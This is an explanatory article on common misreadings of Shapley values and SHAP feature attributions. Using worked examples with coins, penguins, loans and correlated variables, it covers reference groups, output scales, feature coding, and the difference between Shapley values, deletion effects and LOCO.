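# Common misunderstandings and misuses of Shapley values when explaining machine learning predictions

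## What a Shapley value of a feature measures

In machine learning, a Shapley value is the part of a model's prediction attributed to one of the model's inputs, which are usually called features. A model that estimates apartment prices, for example, might have the area, the floor and the presence of a nearby park as features. For a given apartment, Shapley values divide the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction, usually the average over many apartments, among the features. Each feature's share can be positive or negative. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among people. It became popular for explaining models after 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods and a software package that estimate Shapley values for model predictions.

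Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, gives the example of a 50-square-metre apartment on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The model predicts a price of €300,000 and its average prediction is €310,000, so the difference to divide among the features is −€10,000. One possible division is +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area, €0 for the floor and −€50,000 for the cat ban. How these numbers are calculated determines whether they mean what readers readily assume, for example that the ban costs the owner €50,000 or that the estimate would fall by €30,000 without the park.

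### Coalitions and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v that assigns a number to every coalition. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the empty coalition has value 0. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Molnar's example of such a game is a shared taxi. Alice, Bob and Charlie want to split the $51 fare for a ride home together. Alone, Alice would pay $15, Bob $25 (he insists on a luxury car) and Charlie, who lives further out, $38. Alice and Bob live together and would pay $25 as a pair. Alice and Charlie would pay $41, and Bob and Charlie $51. Alice adds $15 to the fare if the taxi is empty, $3 if only Charlie is in it, and nothing if Bob is in it, with or without Charlie. Her fair share is presumably between $0 and $15, but these marginal contributions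 alone do not determine the exact amount.

Shapley's solution is to average them in a particular way. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Line the players up in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely, and let P be the set of players ahead of i. The value of the game to player i is then

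φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Three passengers can line up in six ways. Alice comes first in two of them, last in two, second behind Bob in one and second behind Charlie in one, so her share is (2 × 15 + 2 × 0 + 0 + 3) / 6 = $5.50. The same calculation gives Bob $15.50 and Charlie $30, and the three shares add up to the $51 fare.

The fare does not depend on the sequence in which the people already in the taxi got in, so one can group the orders by coalition. If S has s members, they can line up ahead of i in s! ways, and the other n − s − 1 players can line up behind i in (n − s − 1)! ways. Counting the orders like this gives the subset form of the formula, the one that papers on machine learning usually print:

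φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum now runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The weights are less mysterious than they look. Each coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, but there are many coalitions of middling size to share it, and only one empty coalition and only one that contains everybody except i. In a game with ten players, what i adds when the other nine are already present enters the average with a weight of one tenth, and so does what i adds alone, while each of the 126 possible coalitions of four other players gets a weight of only 1/1260.

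### The axioms

Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division should satisfy, and proved that only this formula satisfies them all. Textbooks now usually list four such conditions, or axioms, and each has a counterpart for predictions.

Efficiency means that the players' values sum to the value of the full coalition. For a prediction, the features' Shapley values are in the units of the model's output and sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction.

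Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value. Two features with identical influence on the prediction therefore get equal credit, regardless of column order. Explanation methods that add features one at a time along a single path lack this property.

Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero. Likewise, a feature has a Shapley value of zero if learning it never changes the output of the value function, whatever else is already known about the case.

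Additivity means that when two games with the same players are combined, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the separate games. This is useful for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, because one can compute a feature's Shapley value for each tree and average the results.

Shapley's own list has only three axioms, according to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because his version of efficiency implies both the modern efficiency axiom and the null player axiom. It applies to any coalition T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, and it requires the members of T to share exactly v(T). The set of all players meets this condition, which gives efficiency in the modern sense. If player i adds nothing to any coalition, the set of all players except i also meets it and has the same value, so the other players share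 the full total and i gets zero.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the Shapley formula is unique only when all the axioms are required. For any two of symmetry, dummy and additivity, some other division satisfies those two and violates the third. Molnar concedes that no definition of fairness would win everyone's agreement and calls Shapley's a specific, fairly egalitarian one. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, raise a limit that matters more for interpreting explanations when they warn against conflating axioms about the game with axioms about the model. An analyst can build several different games from one model, each with its own Shapley values that satisfy every axiom.

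### Turning a prediction into a game

In the taxi example, every coalition of passengers had a known fare. But a model normally needs all of its inputs at once, so it has no output for "park and floor known, the rest unknown". Someone has to define that output, and much of the method's history consists of different ways to do so.

Kumar and colleagues trace the use of Shapley values in linear regression to a 1987 proposal. In that proposal, the value of a coalition was the share of variance that a regression on those predictors alone could explain, so the game described a whole dataset. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to individual predictions of any classifier. Their 2010 paper, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, responded to simpler methods that masked one feature at a time and recorded the change in the prediction. Their counterexample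 is the logical expression 1 OR 1. Masking either input alone leaves the result at 1, so these methods would wrongly give both inputs no importance.

Averaging over coalitions fixes this. When both inputs are unknown, the result is 1 with probability 3/4. Once either input is known to be 1, the result is certain to be 1. The input that becomes known first therefore adds 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input has a Shapley value of 1/8, and the two values sum to the full rise from 3/4 to 1.

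In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated the value of a coalition by retraining the classifier on only the features in it. In 2010, they instead used a single trained classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the unknown features, weighting each value equally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. They proved that only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable within that form. Their SHAP values use the expected prediction given the known features as the value function. The 2010 method had drawn little attention, and Molnar attributes SHAP's greater success to a prestigious venue, good timing, continued research and an open-source package. The earlier papers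 had come without code.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the result. The 2009 method, the 2010 method and SHAP all explain a prediction and summarise the result with the Shapley value. They differ only in how they remove features.

So before any number exists, an analyst has to make the following choices, or accept the software's defaults for them:

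- The model output. For a classifier this may be a probability or the logarithm of the odds, and the shares come in whichever unit the analyst picks. It is also possible to explain the model's error on a case in place of its prediction.
- The reference data, meaning the cases against which to compare the prediction and from which to draw values for absent features. They can be a whole dataset, a subgroup or a single case, and a different choice can put a different feature at the top of the list.
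- The rule for absent features. The marginal rule is to fill them in from the reference data without regard to the known features. The conditional rule is to fill them in with values that are likely given the known features.
- The inputs that count as features. Two columns that carry the same information can enter the game as two players or as one.

Here x is the case to explain, x_S is its known values, and X is a random case from the reference data. Under the marginal rule, the expected prediction for coalition S is E[f(x_S, X_rest)], and under the conditional rule it is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Subtracting the average prediction from either one gives the empty coalition the value 0 and doesn't change any marginal contribution. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional". The two rules agree when the features are independent of one another but can differ a great deal otherwise, and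 researchers dispute which to prefer. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule but, to make the computation feasible, offered an approximation that assumes independent features, which amounts to the marginal rule.

The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* works through one step of the apartment calculation under the marginal rule, finding the contribution of the cat ban when the park and the area are already in the coalition. It draws another apartment at random from the data and substitutes that apartment's floor, here the first floor. The model predicts €310,000 for this composite. Substituting the other apartment's cat policy too, which allows cats, raises the prediction to €320,000, so the ban's marginal contribution in this draw is −€10,000. One repeats this with many random apartments, averages the results, and then does the same for every other coalition. The number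 of coalitions doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion at thirty features, so in most applications the software estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### An example with two coins

A model with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let

f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab,

where a and b are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The output is 10 if both are 0, 14 if only a is 1, 12 if only b is 1 and 22 if both are. The average of these four equally likely outputs is 14.5. The case to explain is a = b = 1, so the Shapley values have to divide 22 − 14.5 = 7.5. Since the coins are independent, it makes no difference which rule fills in the absent one.

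Someone who knows only that a = 1 expects the average of 14 and 22, which is 18. Someone who knows only that b = 1 expects the average of 12 and 22, which is 17. There are two orders in which the coins can become known:

| Order | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 18 − 14.5 = 3.5 | 22 − 18 = 4 |
| b, then a | 22 − 17 = 5 | 17 − 14.5 = 2.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The two values sum to 7.5, as efficiency requires. Neither appears in the formula for f, partly because the term 6ab depends on both coins. An equivalent recipe from Štrumbelj and Kononenko shows how Shapley values divide such a term. Alone, a is worth 3.5 and b is worth 2.5, which makes 6. The remaining 1.5 exists only because both coins are 1, so each gets half of it, which again gives 3.5 + 0.75 = 4.25 for a and 2.5 + 0.75 = 3.25 for b. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in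 the model determines that half of the interaction belongs to a.

Shapley values also depend on which inputs count as features, as the same example shows. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which one column duplicates another. Suppose a third column c always equals b, and the analyst includes it as a feature and uses the conditional rule. Knowing c is as good as knowing b, so whichever comes second adds nothing. Averaging over the six orders of three features gives 4.5 for a and 1.5 each for b and c. The prediction is still 22 and the average still 14.5, but a's value has risen by 0.25 and b's has fallen by more than half. Together, b and c get 3, which is less than b had as a single feature.

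### Linear and additive models

For a linear model the averaging turns out to be unnecessary. Take

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

and the marginal rule. As long as feature j is absent, its term contributes βⱼE[Xⱼ] to the expected prediction, where E[Xⱼ] is the feature's mean in the reference data. Once feature j joins the coalition, its term contributes βⱼxⱼ. All the other terms stay as they were. The marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

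φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]).

In words, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The Shapley values of all features sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If the two-coin model had no interaction term, so that f = 10 + 4a + 2b, the Shapley values at a = b = 1 would be 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. They sum to 3, the difference between the prediction of 16 and the average of 13.

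A feature whose value equals its mean gets a Shapley value of zero here, however large its coefficient. Unlike the coefficient, which describes the model as a whole, the Shapley value also depends on the case being explained and on the reference data.

The argument also holds for any additive model, which is a sum of functions of one feature each. The term βⱼxⱼ becomes some function gⱼ(xⱼ), and the same steps give φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]. The argument requires a model without interactions, and either the marginal rule or independent features. Chen and colleagues show that under the conditional rule, correlated features share credit even in a linear model. Intuitions from linear regression can therefore be correct for one model and wrong for another, even though the chart looks the same.

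### Global importance and dependence plots

So far each Shapley value has belonged to one feature in one case. Analysts often compute the values for every case in a dataset, which produces a matrix with one row per case and one column per feature. The lecture slides *Global SHAP methods* define a feature's global importance as the average of the absolute values in its column. For the two coins the full matrix is short:

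| a | b | Prediction | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 2.75 | −3.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | −4.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −2.75 | −1.75 |

Each row sums to the prediction minus 14.5. Each column sums to zero, so both coins would appear unimportant without absolute values. With them, the global importance of a is 3.5 and that of b is 2.5. These figures are in the units of the model's output and show the typical size of a feature's share, but not its direction. They also don't measure how accurate the predictions are, because the calculation doesn't use the true outcomes when the output being explained is the prediction itself.

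A dependence plot shows the detail that is lost in the average. It has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. For coin a, the dots at a = 1 have Shapley values of 4.25 and 2.75, and those at a = 0 have values of −2.75 and −4.25. The vertical spread at a single value of a comes from the interaction, because the credit for a = 1 depends on how coin b landed. An additive model under the marginal rule has no such spread, and the dots trace the function gⱼ, shifted up or down so that its average is zero. If the model is linear, they lie on a straight line with slope βⱼ that crosses zero at the feature's mean.

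A feature's Shapley value, such as the 4.25 for a, is the average change in the model's expected output from learning that feature's value in this case. The average is over all the orders in which the features could become known, and in each order the expected output starts at the reference prediction and ends at the actual one.

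## Ignoring the comparison group: one penguin explained two ways

Shapley values divide the difference between the model's prediction for one case and a reference prediction, which comes from the reference data. An analyst who changes the reference data can therefore get a different explanation of the same prediction by the same model. Charts of Shapley values usually show the reference prediction near the edge, and a reader who overlooks it may take the values for facts about the case alone, such as that an apartment is cheap because of its cat ban or that a bird looks male because of its weight.

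### The penguin and its species

The chapter *Shapley Values* demonstrates this with a random forest that predicts the sex of penguins from their species, body mass, flipper length, bill length and bill depth. The data cover 333 Adelie, Chinstrap and Gentoo penguins from an Antarctic archipelago, according to *Data and Models*, another chapter of the same textbook. The forest correctly classified 92% of the penguins in the test data.

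The prediction to explain is for a male Adelie. The forest gives it a probability of 0.21 of being female, against an average of 0.51 over all penguins, so the Shapley values must sum to about −0.30. With all penguins as the reference, most features lower the probability, but bill length raises it more than any other feature does. The chapter then repeats the calculation with only Adelies as the reference, and this time the bird's body mass explains the low probability.

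The species averages below suggest why. They come from the page of palmerpenguins, a software package that distributes the data. Gorman, Williams and Fraser (2014), the biologists who collected the data, found in *Ecological Sexual Dimorphism and Environmental Variability within a Community of Antarctic Penguins* that male Adelies are about 20% heavier than females and have bills about 9% longer. They sampled breeding pairs, so about half of their Adelies are male, and one can estimate a typical male's measurements from the species averages and these differences.

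| Penguins | Bill length | Body mass |
|---|---|---|
| Average Adelie | 38.8 mm | 3,701 g |
| Average Chinstrap | 48.8 mm | 3,733 g |
| Average Gentoo | 47.5 mm | 5,076 g |
| Average of all penguins | about 44 mm | about 4,200 g |
| Typical male Adelie | about 40.5 mm | about 4,040 g |

In all three species, males on average have longer bills and weigh more than females. A typical male Adelie has a shorter bill and weighs slightly less than the average penguin, which could suggest a female. But it has a longer bill and weighs clearly more than the average Adelie. These averages show how a 40.5 mm bill can be short in one comparison and long in another, but they can't reproduce the Shapley values, because a random forest is not a linear model and the penguin being explained may not be typical.

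Species gets a Shapley value of exactly zero in the second explanation, because every reference penguin is an Adelie and replacing the bird's species with a reference penguin's never changes anything. The reference prediction probably stays close to one half, because about half of the Adelies are female too. Someone who looked only at that number might not notice that the comparison group had changed.

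Both explanations are correct, but the second is probably more useful to a biologist who can see that the bird is an Adelie, because the first mixes differences between species into a question about sex.

### A contrast nobody asked about

Kumar and colleagues connect the choice of reference to a 2019 review by Tim Miller of research on how people explain things to one another. Miller concluded that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not happen, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?" For Shapley values, the question is "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no case whose prediction equals the average, and then nobody who understands the situation would have expected it.

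The two-coin model, for example, never outputs its average of 14.5. For the penguin, the average of 0.51 amounts to "can't tell", and few people would ask why a bird looks more male than one whose sex is unclear.

There is a partial reply to this objection in Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*. They prove that, under the marginal rule, a Shapley value relative to a group is the average of the Shapley values relative to each member of the group. For the two coins, with a = b = 1 as the case to explain, this gives:

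| Reference toss | Its output | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 14.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The last row contains the earlier Shapley values. No toss produces 14.5, but 4.25 still summarizes four comparisons with tosses that do occur. The remaining objection is that the summary may combine comparisons that are barely related.

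Merrick and Taly found a case where the comparison group matters. Their model predicted 210 bike rentals for the 9 p.m. hour on one day, against an average of 151. The hour of the day had a Shapley value of only 3 rentals, which makes it look irrelevant. Yet it had the largest value of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference hour. It added 140 rentals relative to a group of quiet hours, with an average prediction of 28, and subtracted 247 relative to a group of busy hours, with an average of 375. Across the whole dataset, the positive and negative values almost cancelled out.

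### Choosing the reference to fit the question

Merrick and Taly therefore want the person who asks for an explanation to choose the reference deliberately. They call their procedure "formulate, approximate, explain". The first step is to formulate a contrastive question, which determines the reference cases. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the natural comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. The second step is to draw cases from that group and approximate the Shapley values relative to each of them. In the last step, the analyst checks that an average doesn't hide opposite signs, then summarises the results and reports how uncertain the summary is. In the bike example, the estimate for the hour of the day was −10 rentals with 100 randomly drawn reference hours, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval shrank to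 between 0.0 and 5.1.

Kumar and colleagues take an example from Miller's review that is a good test of the proposal. Beetles of one species grow long wings if they live at the right temperature and have either of two mutations. When asked why one beetle has long wings and another does not, people prefer to cite the temperature over either mutation, because the temperature is necessary and each mutation could be replaced by the other. Kumar and colleagues argue that this preference conflicts with dividing the credit among all three factors.

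But the division of credit depends on which beetle we compare against. Suppose the output is 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones, and take a beetle that has both mutations and lives at the right temperature. Compared with a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at the wrong temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. If the comparison beetle has both mutations and differs only in living at the wrong temperature, the temperature gets all the credit. In this example, at least, a well-chosen reference produces the explanation that people prefer.

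Merrick and Taly also apply their procedure to a refused loan. They trained a model with five features on data from the lender Lending Club to predict whether a borrower will default, and assumed a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. One high-income borrower scored 0.28, which was over the cut-off. The average score was 0.14 among all applicants and 0.05 among accepted ones.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
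|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Difference to explain | 0.14 | 0.23 |

(The values fall 0.01 short of the difference in each column because of rounding.)

The number of recently opened accounts ranks first in both columns, so the choice of reference doesn't change the main finding. It does matter for the last three features, credit score, income and debt. From the first column, the borrower might conclude that they played no part in the refusal, but in the second column they make up almost a third of the total. The first column includes comparisons with other applicants who were also above the cut-off, and these can't show what separates a refusal from an acceptance.

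As with the essay grades, one could narrow the comparison group further, to applicants who only just got a loan. Their scores are closer to the cut-off than the average accepted score, so there would be a smaller difference to explain, and the features could rank in a different order. This comparison suits a borrower who asks what made the difference in a close decision. Even then, the borrower can't learn from the values which change would get the loan approved.

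People can also abuse the freedom to choose a reference group. Suppose a lender explains why its model refused a woman a loan by comparing her only with other women. Her sex then gets a Shapley value of zero, just as species did for the penguin, even if the model gives every woman a worse score. Anyone who checks a model for discrimination needs a reference group in which the sensitive feature varies.

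### Probability or log-odds

The scale of the output, such as probability or log-odds, is a second choice that is easy to miss. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A Shapley value of 1 on this scale does not correspond to a fixed change in percentage points. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 1% only to 2.7%.

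The scale can even change the sign of a Shapley value. Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from a single feature, income, and the reference data consist of two people with risks of 1% and 50%. The applicant's risk is 15%. With only one feature, its Shapley value is the entire difference from the average:

| Scale | Applicant | Average of the two references | Shapley value of income |
|---|---|---|---|
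| Probability | 15% | 25.5% | −10.5 percentage points |
| Log-odds | −1.73 | −2.30 | +0.56 |

So income lowers this applicant's risk on one scale and raises it on the other. Both calculations are correct. The average of the log-odds differs from the log-odds of the average probability because the logarithm gives the very low risk of 1% much more influence. A reader who cares about the probability of default should get values on that scale. Log-odds can be convenient for an analyst whose model is additive on that scale, because the simple formula for additive models applies. Converting to probabilities introduces interactions between the features.

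### Age in years or in bands

How a feature is coded can matter as much as the scale. Suppose a credit score rises by one point per year of age, and the four reference applicants are aged 30, 40, 50 and 60. Their average age is 45, so the Shapley value of age for a 30-year-old applicant is 30 − 45 = −15 points.

Now the analyst sorts ages into two bands, under 50 and 50 or over, and gives the model the average age of each band, 35 or 55. The overall average is still 45, but the applicant counts as 35, so age has a value of −10. If income has a value of −12, age drops from first place to second, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The five points missing from age's value are also missing from the total, because the values now add up to the score of a 35-year-old.

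The effect can be large on real data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Grouping age into bands moved its rank by as many as 20 places for some people, and where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. These figures include the effect of retraining the model on the banded ages. When Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and only grouped age into 12 bands, the size of age's Shapley value for one person fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

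### What to state alongside the values

Readers can interpret Shapley values only if the analyst reports the choices behind them, such as the reference data and the rule for absent features, along with the average prediction, the unit of the output and how the features are coded. Values estimated from a sample also need a margin of error.

Most of this fits into a few sentences. For the refused loan, "The main reason was the number of recently opened accounts" omits the comparison group. A readable version that includes it would be: "The model predicts a 0.28 probability of default for this applicant, compared with an average of 0.05 among accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts contributes 0.11 of the 0.23 difference."

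## Reading a value as the effect of deleting the feature: a top-ranked variable that can be dropped at no cost

In the refused loan, recently opened accounts contributed 0.11 of the 0.23 by which the applicant's score exceeded the average among accepted applicants. A reader might conclude that the score would be 0.11 lower if the model had no information about those accounts. An analyst who sees a feature at the top of a global importance chart might conclude that the model would be much less accurate without it, and that the features at the bottom can be removed safely. Both mistake the Shapley value for a deletion effect, which is the change in a prediction, or in accuracy, that results from withholding one feature and keeping all the others. The feature with the highest Shapley value can even be the only one whose deletion effect is zero.

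### What "without the feature" can mean

In the two-coin model f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, the output is 22 when both coins are 1. There are at least four ways to measure what coin a does for that output:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a from the trained model | 22 − 17 | 5 |
| Retraining the model without a | 22 − 17 | 5 |
| Switching a to 0 | 22 − 12 | 10 |
| Shapley value of a | (3.5 + 5) / 2 | 4.25 |

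Withholding feature a leaves only b = 1 known, and the expected output is then 17. Retraining means fitting a new model to data without feature a. If the outcomes follow f, the new model also predicts 17 whenever b = 1. Switching a to 0 is a what-if change, in which the model still receives feature a but with a different value.

The first two rows agree because the coins are independent. Suppose instead that a table of apartments lists the area twice, in square metres and in square feet, and that the trained model uses only the square metres. Shuffling the square-metre column makes the predictions much worse. But if we delete that column and train a new model, it learns from the square feet and predicts just as well. MCML (2025), a machine learning centre in Munich, describes both the shuffling procedure, called permutation feature importance, and the retraining procedure, called leave-one-covariate-out,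 or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistical term for a feature).

The Shapley value is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions, and the deletion effect is one of them. It is the contribution to the coalition of all the other features, and it has a weight of 1/n when there are n features. The rest of the weight goes to contributions to smaller coalitions. If a feature adds less as more of the others become known, as overlapping features typically do, its deletion effect is the smallest of its marginal contributions and the Shapley value is larger. If it adds more, as coin a does because of the interaction, the Shapley value is smaller than the deletion effect.

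### First place for a redundant variable

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, constructed a small network of variables in which the gap is easy to calculate. Three independent variables A, B and C cause a target T, and a fourth variable S is a noisy sum of the same three:

T = A + B + C + noise,
S = A + B + C + other noise.

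A, B, C and the two noise terms each have mean 0 and variance 4. T is like an exam result that depends on three skills and luck, and S is like a mock exam result that depends on the same skills but different luck.

The value function is R², the share of the variance in T that a linear regression on the coalition's variables explains. This game concerns accuracy over a whole dataset, and every coalition gets its own regression, so deleting a variable here means retraining without it. S makes the following marginal contributions:

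| Already in the coalition | R² without S | R² with S | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| One of A, B, C | 1/4 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Two of A, B, C | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| A, B and C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The first row follows from the variances of S and T, which are both 16, and their covariance, which is 12 because they share the sum A + B + C. The R² of a regression on S alone is 12² / (16 × 16) = 9/16. Once A is known, subtracting it from S and T leaves each with a variance of 12, of which 8 is shared, so S explains a further 8² / 12 = 16/3 of the variance in T, or one third of the total 16. With two variables known, the remainders have a variance of 8 and share 4, so S explains a further 4² / 8 = 2, or one eighth of the total. With all three known, all that remains of S is its own noise, which is unrelated to T.

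Each coalition size has a total weight of 1/4, so the Shapley value of S is

φ_S = (9/16 + 1/3 + 1/8 + 0) / 4 = 49/192 ≈ 0.255.

The full R² is 3/4, which leaves 95/192 for the other three. By symmetry they get 95/576 each, or about 0.165.

So S ranks first, with a value about one and a half times that of A. Yet deleting S leaves R² at 3/4, while deleting A lowers it to 5/8. A school that has measured all three skills can predict the result equally well without the mock exam, but its prediction would be worse if it left out any one of the skills.

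The calculation is correct. S is the best single predictor of T, and it would be useful if some of the skills were missing from the data. Three quarters of the weight in the average goes to coalitions that lack at least one of A, B and C. An analyst who has all three and wants to know whether S can be dropped needs only the last row of the table.

Ma and Tourani also proved that if a single variable contains everything a feature can reveal about the target, and the reverse isn't true, the variable always has a higher Shapley value than the feature. This is partly reassuring, but it doesn't cover S, which becomes redundant only when A, B and C are taken together.

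In their second example, the ranking is even further from the deletion effects. The target T is usually 1 when two binary variables A and B are equal and usually 0 when they differ. A third variable C determines which combination of A and B is likely. The best possible classifier predicts T correctly 52.5% of the time from A or B alone, hardly better than chance, and 90% of the time from both. C alone gives about 82%, and adding C to A and B gives no improvement. The Shapley values are 0.219 for C and 0.090 each for A and B, so the redundant variable gets more credit than the two necessary ones combined.

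A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when dropping it would lose no information about the outcome. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated an outcome that depends only on the first of two features, which have a correlation of 0.6. The second feature explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance by itself but nothing more once the first is included, so its Shapley value is the average of 36% and 0, or 18%. They regard this as a false discovery. Shapley values violate the minimal axiom they propose, under which a feature's importance is zero exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

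The axiom in effect requires an importance measure to assign zero to exactly those features that can be deleted without making predictions worse. That makes sense for a scientist searching for the few genes that carry separate information about a disease, but it is a poor argument against Shapley values for someone who wants to know which measurements are informative when others may be missing. Reyero Lobo and colleagues themselves call the notion of importance inherently subjective.

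### Choosing features by rank

Many analysts use Shapley values to decide which features to keep. According to Ma and Tourani, they typically keep a fixed number of top-ranked features or repeatedly remove the feature with the lowest Shapley value.

In the network with the noisy sum, the first procedure works well if we keep one or two variables. S is the best single variable, and S with any one of the others reaches an R² of 7/12, against 1/2 for the best pair without S. If we keep three, however, the procedure selects S and two of the causes, with an R² of 5/8, while A, B and C together would reach 3/4. The second procedure goes wrong at the first step, because A, B and C tie for last place and it has to drop one of them.

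Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that the Shapley axioms themselves can work against the goals of feature selection. They illustrate this with toy counterexamples, and others are easy to construct.

Suppose three passengers share a taxi along one road, the fare depends only on who goes farthest, and the fares to their stops are 3, 7 and 10. All three split the first 3 equally, the last two split the next 4, and the last passenger pays the final 3, so their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. This is a sensible way to split a fare. But if the passengers are features and the fares are accuracy scores, the third feature achieves the full 10 alone, and an analyst who keeps every feature with a positive Shapley value keeps two that add nothing to it.

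Now suppose the second and third features carry the same information, which is worth 7, and the first is worth nothing alone but adds 3 to either of them. The Shapley values are then 2, 4 and 4. The two top-ranked features are worth only 7 together, while either of them paired with the first feature, which ranks last, is worth 10.

Low values need as much caution as high ones. If the value function measures the accuracy of the best possible model for each coalition, no marginal contribution is negative, because a good model can ignore a useless feature. A Shapley value of exactly zero then implies that deleting the feature does not reduce accuracy. If the value is small but positive, the loss from deletion can be as large as n times the Shapley value, where n is the number of features, because the deletion effect has a weight of 1/n and the other terms can all be zero. With 20 features, a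 Shapley value of 0.01 is compatible with a loss of 0.2 in R².

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Ma and Tourani proved their two theorems about misleading rankings by constructing examples. They describe the theorems as possibility results and leave open how common such cases are in real data. A simple check is to train a model on a shortlist of features drawn from the ranking and compare its accuracy on new data with the full model's.

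### LOCO and correlated features

One response to these problems is to report deletion effects in the first place. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue for this and conclude that Shapley values are far more complicated and expensive than LOCO but have little to offer beyond it. They define the LOCO value of feature j as

LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²],

where μ(X) is the expected outcome given all the features and μ₋ⱼ(X) is the expected outcome given all of them except j. This is the increase in the mean squared error from dropping the feature, and it equals the variance of Y times the fall in R². In Ma and Tourani's network, it is 16 × 1/8 = 2 for each of A, B and C, and 0 for S.

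With squared error as the value function, a Shapley value is a weighted average of a feature's LOCO values in all the smaller models that contain it. Verdinelli and Wasserman question the relevance of those models, most of which predict badly. They also object that the average has no clear meaning. LOCO measures a definite increase in error, but it is hard to know what a Shapley value of 7.2 measures, or whether a feature with ten times the value of another is ten times as important. Estimating Shapley values can also require refitting the model thousands of times.

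Defenders of Shapley values often reply that LOCO fails when features are correlated. If two columns are nearly identical, deleting either one costs almost nothing, so both get a LOCO value near zero however much they matter together. The Shapley formula gives them equal, positive shares. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this description but doubt that it solves the problem. They consider the importance of X₁ in the model

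Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise,

where the features are either independent or all identical. If every feature has a variance of 1, the results are:

| Case | Coefficients | Features | LOCO of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

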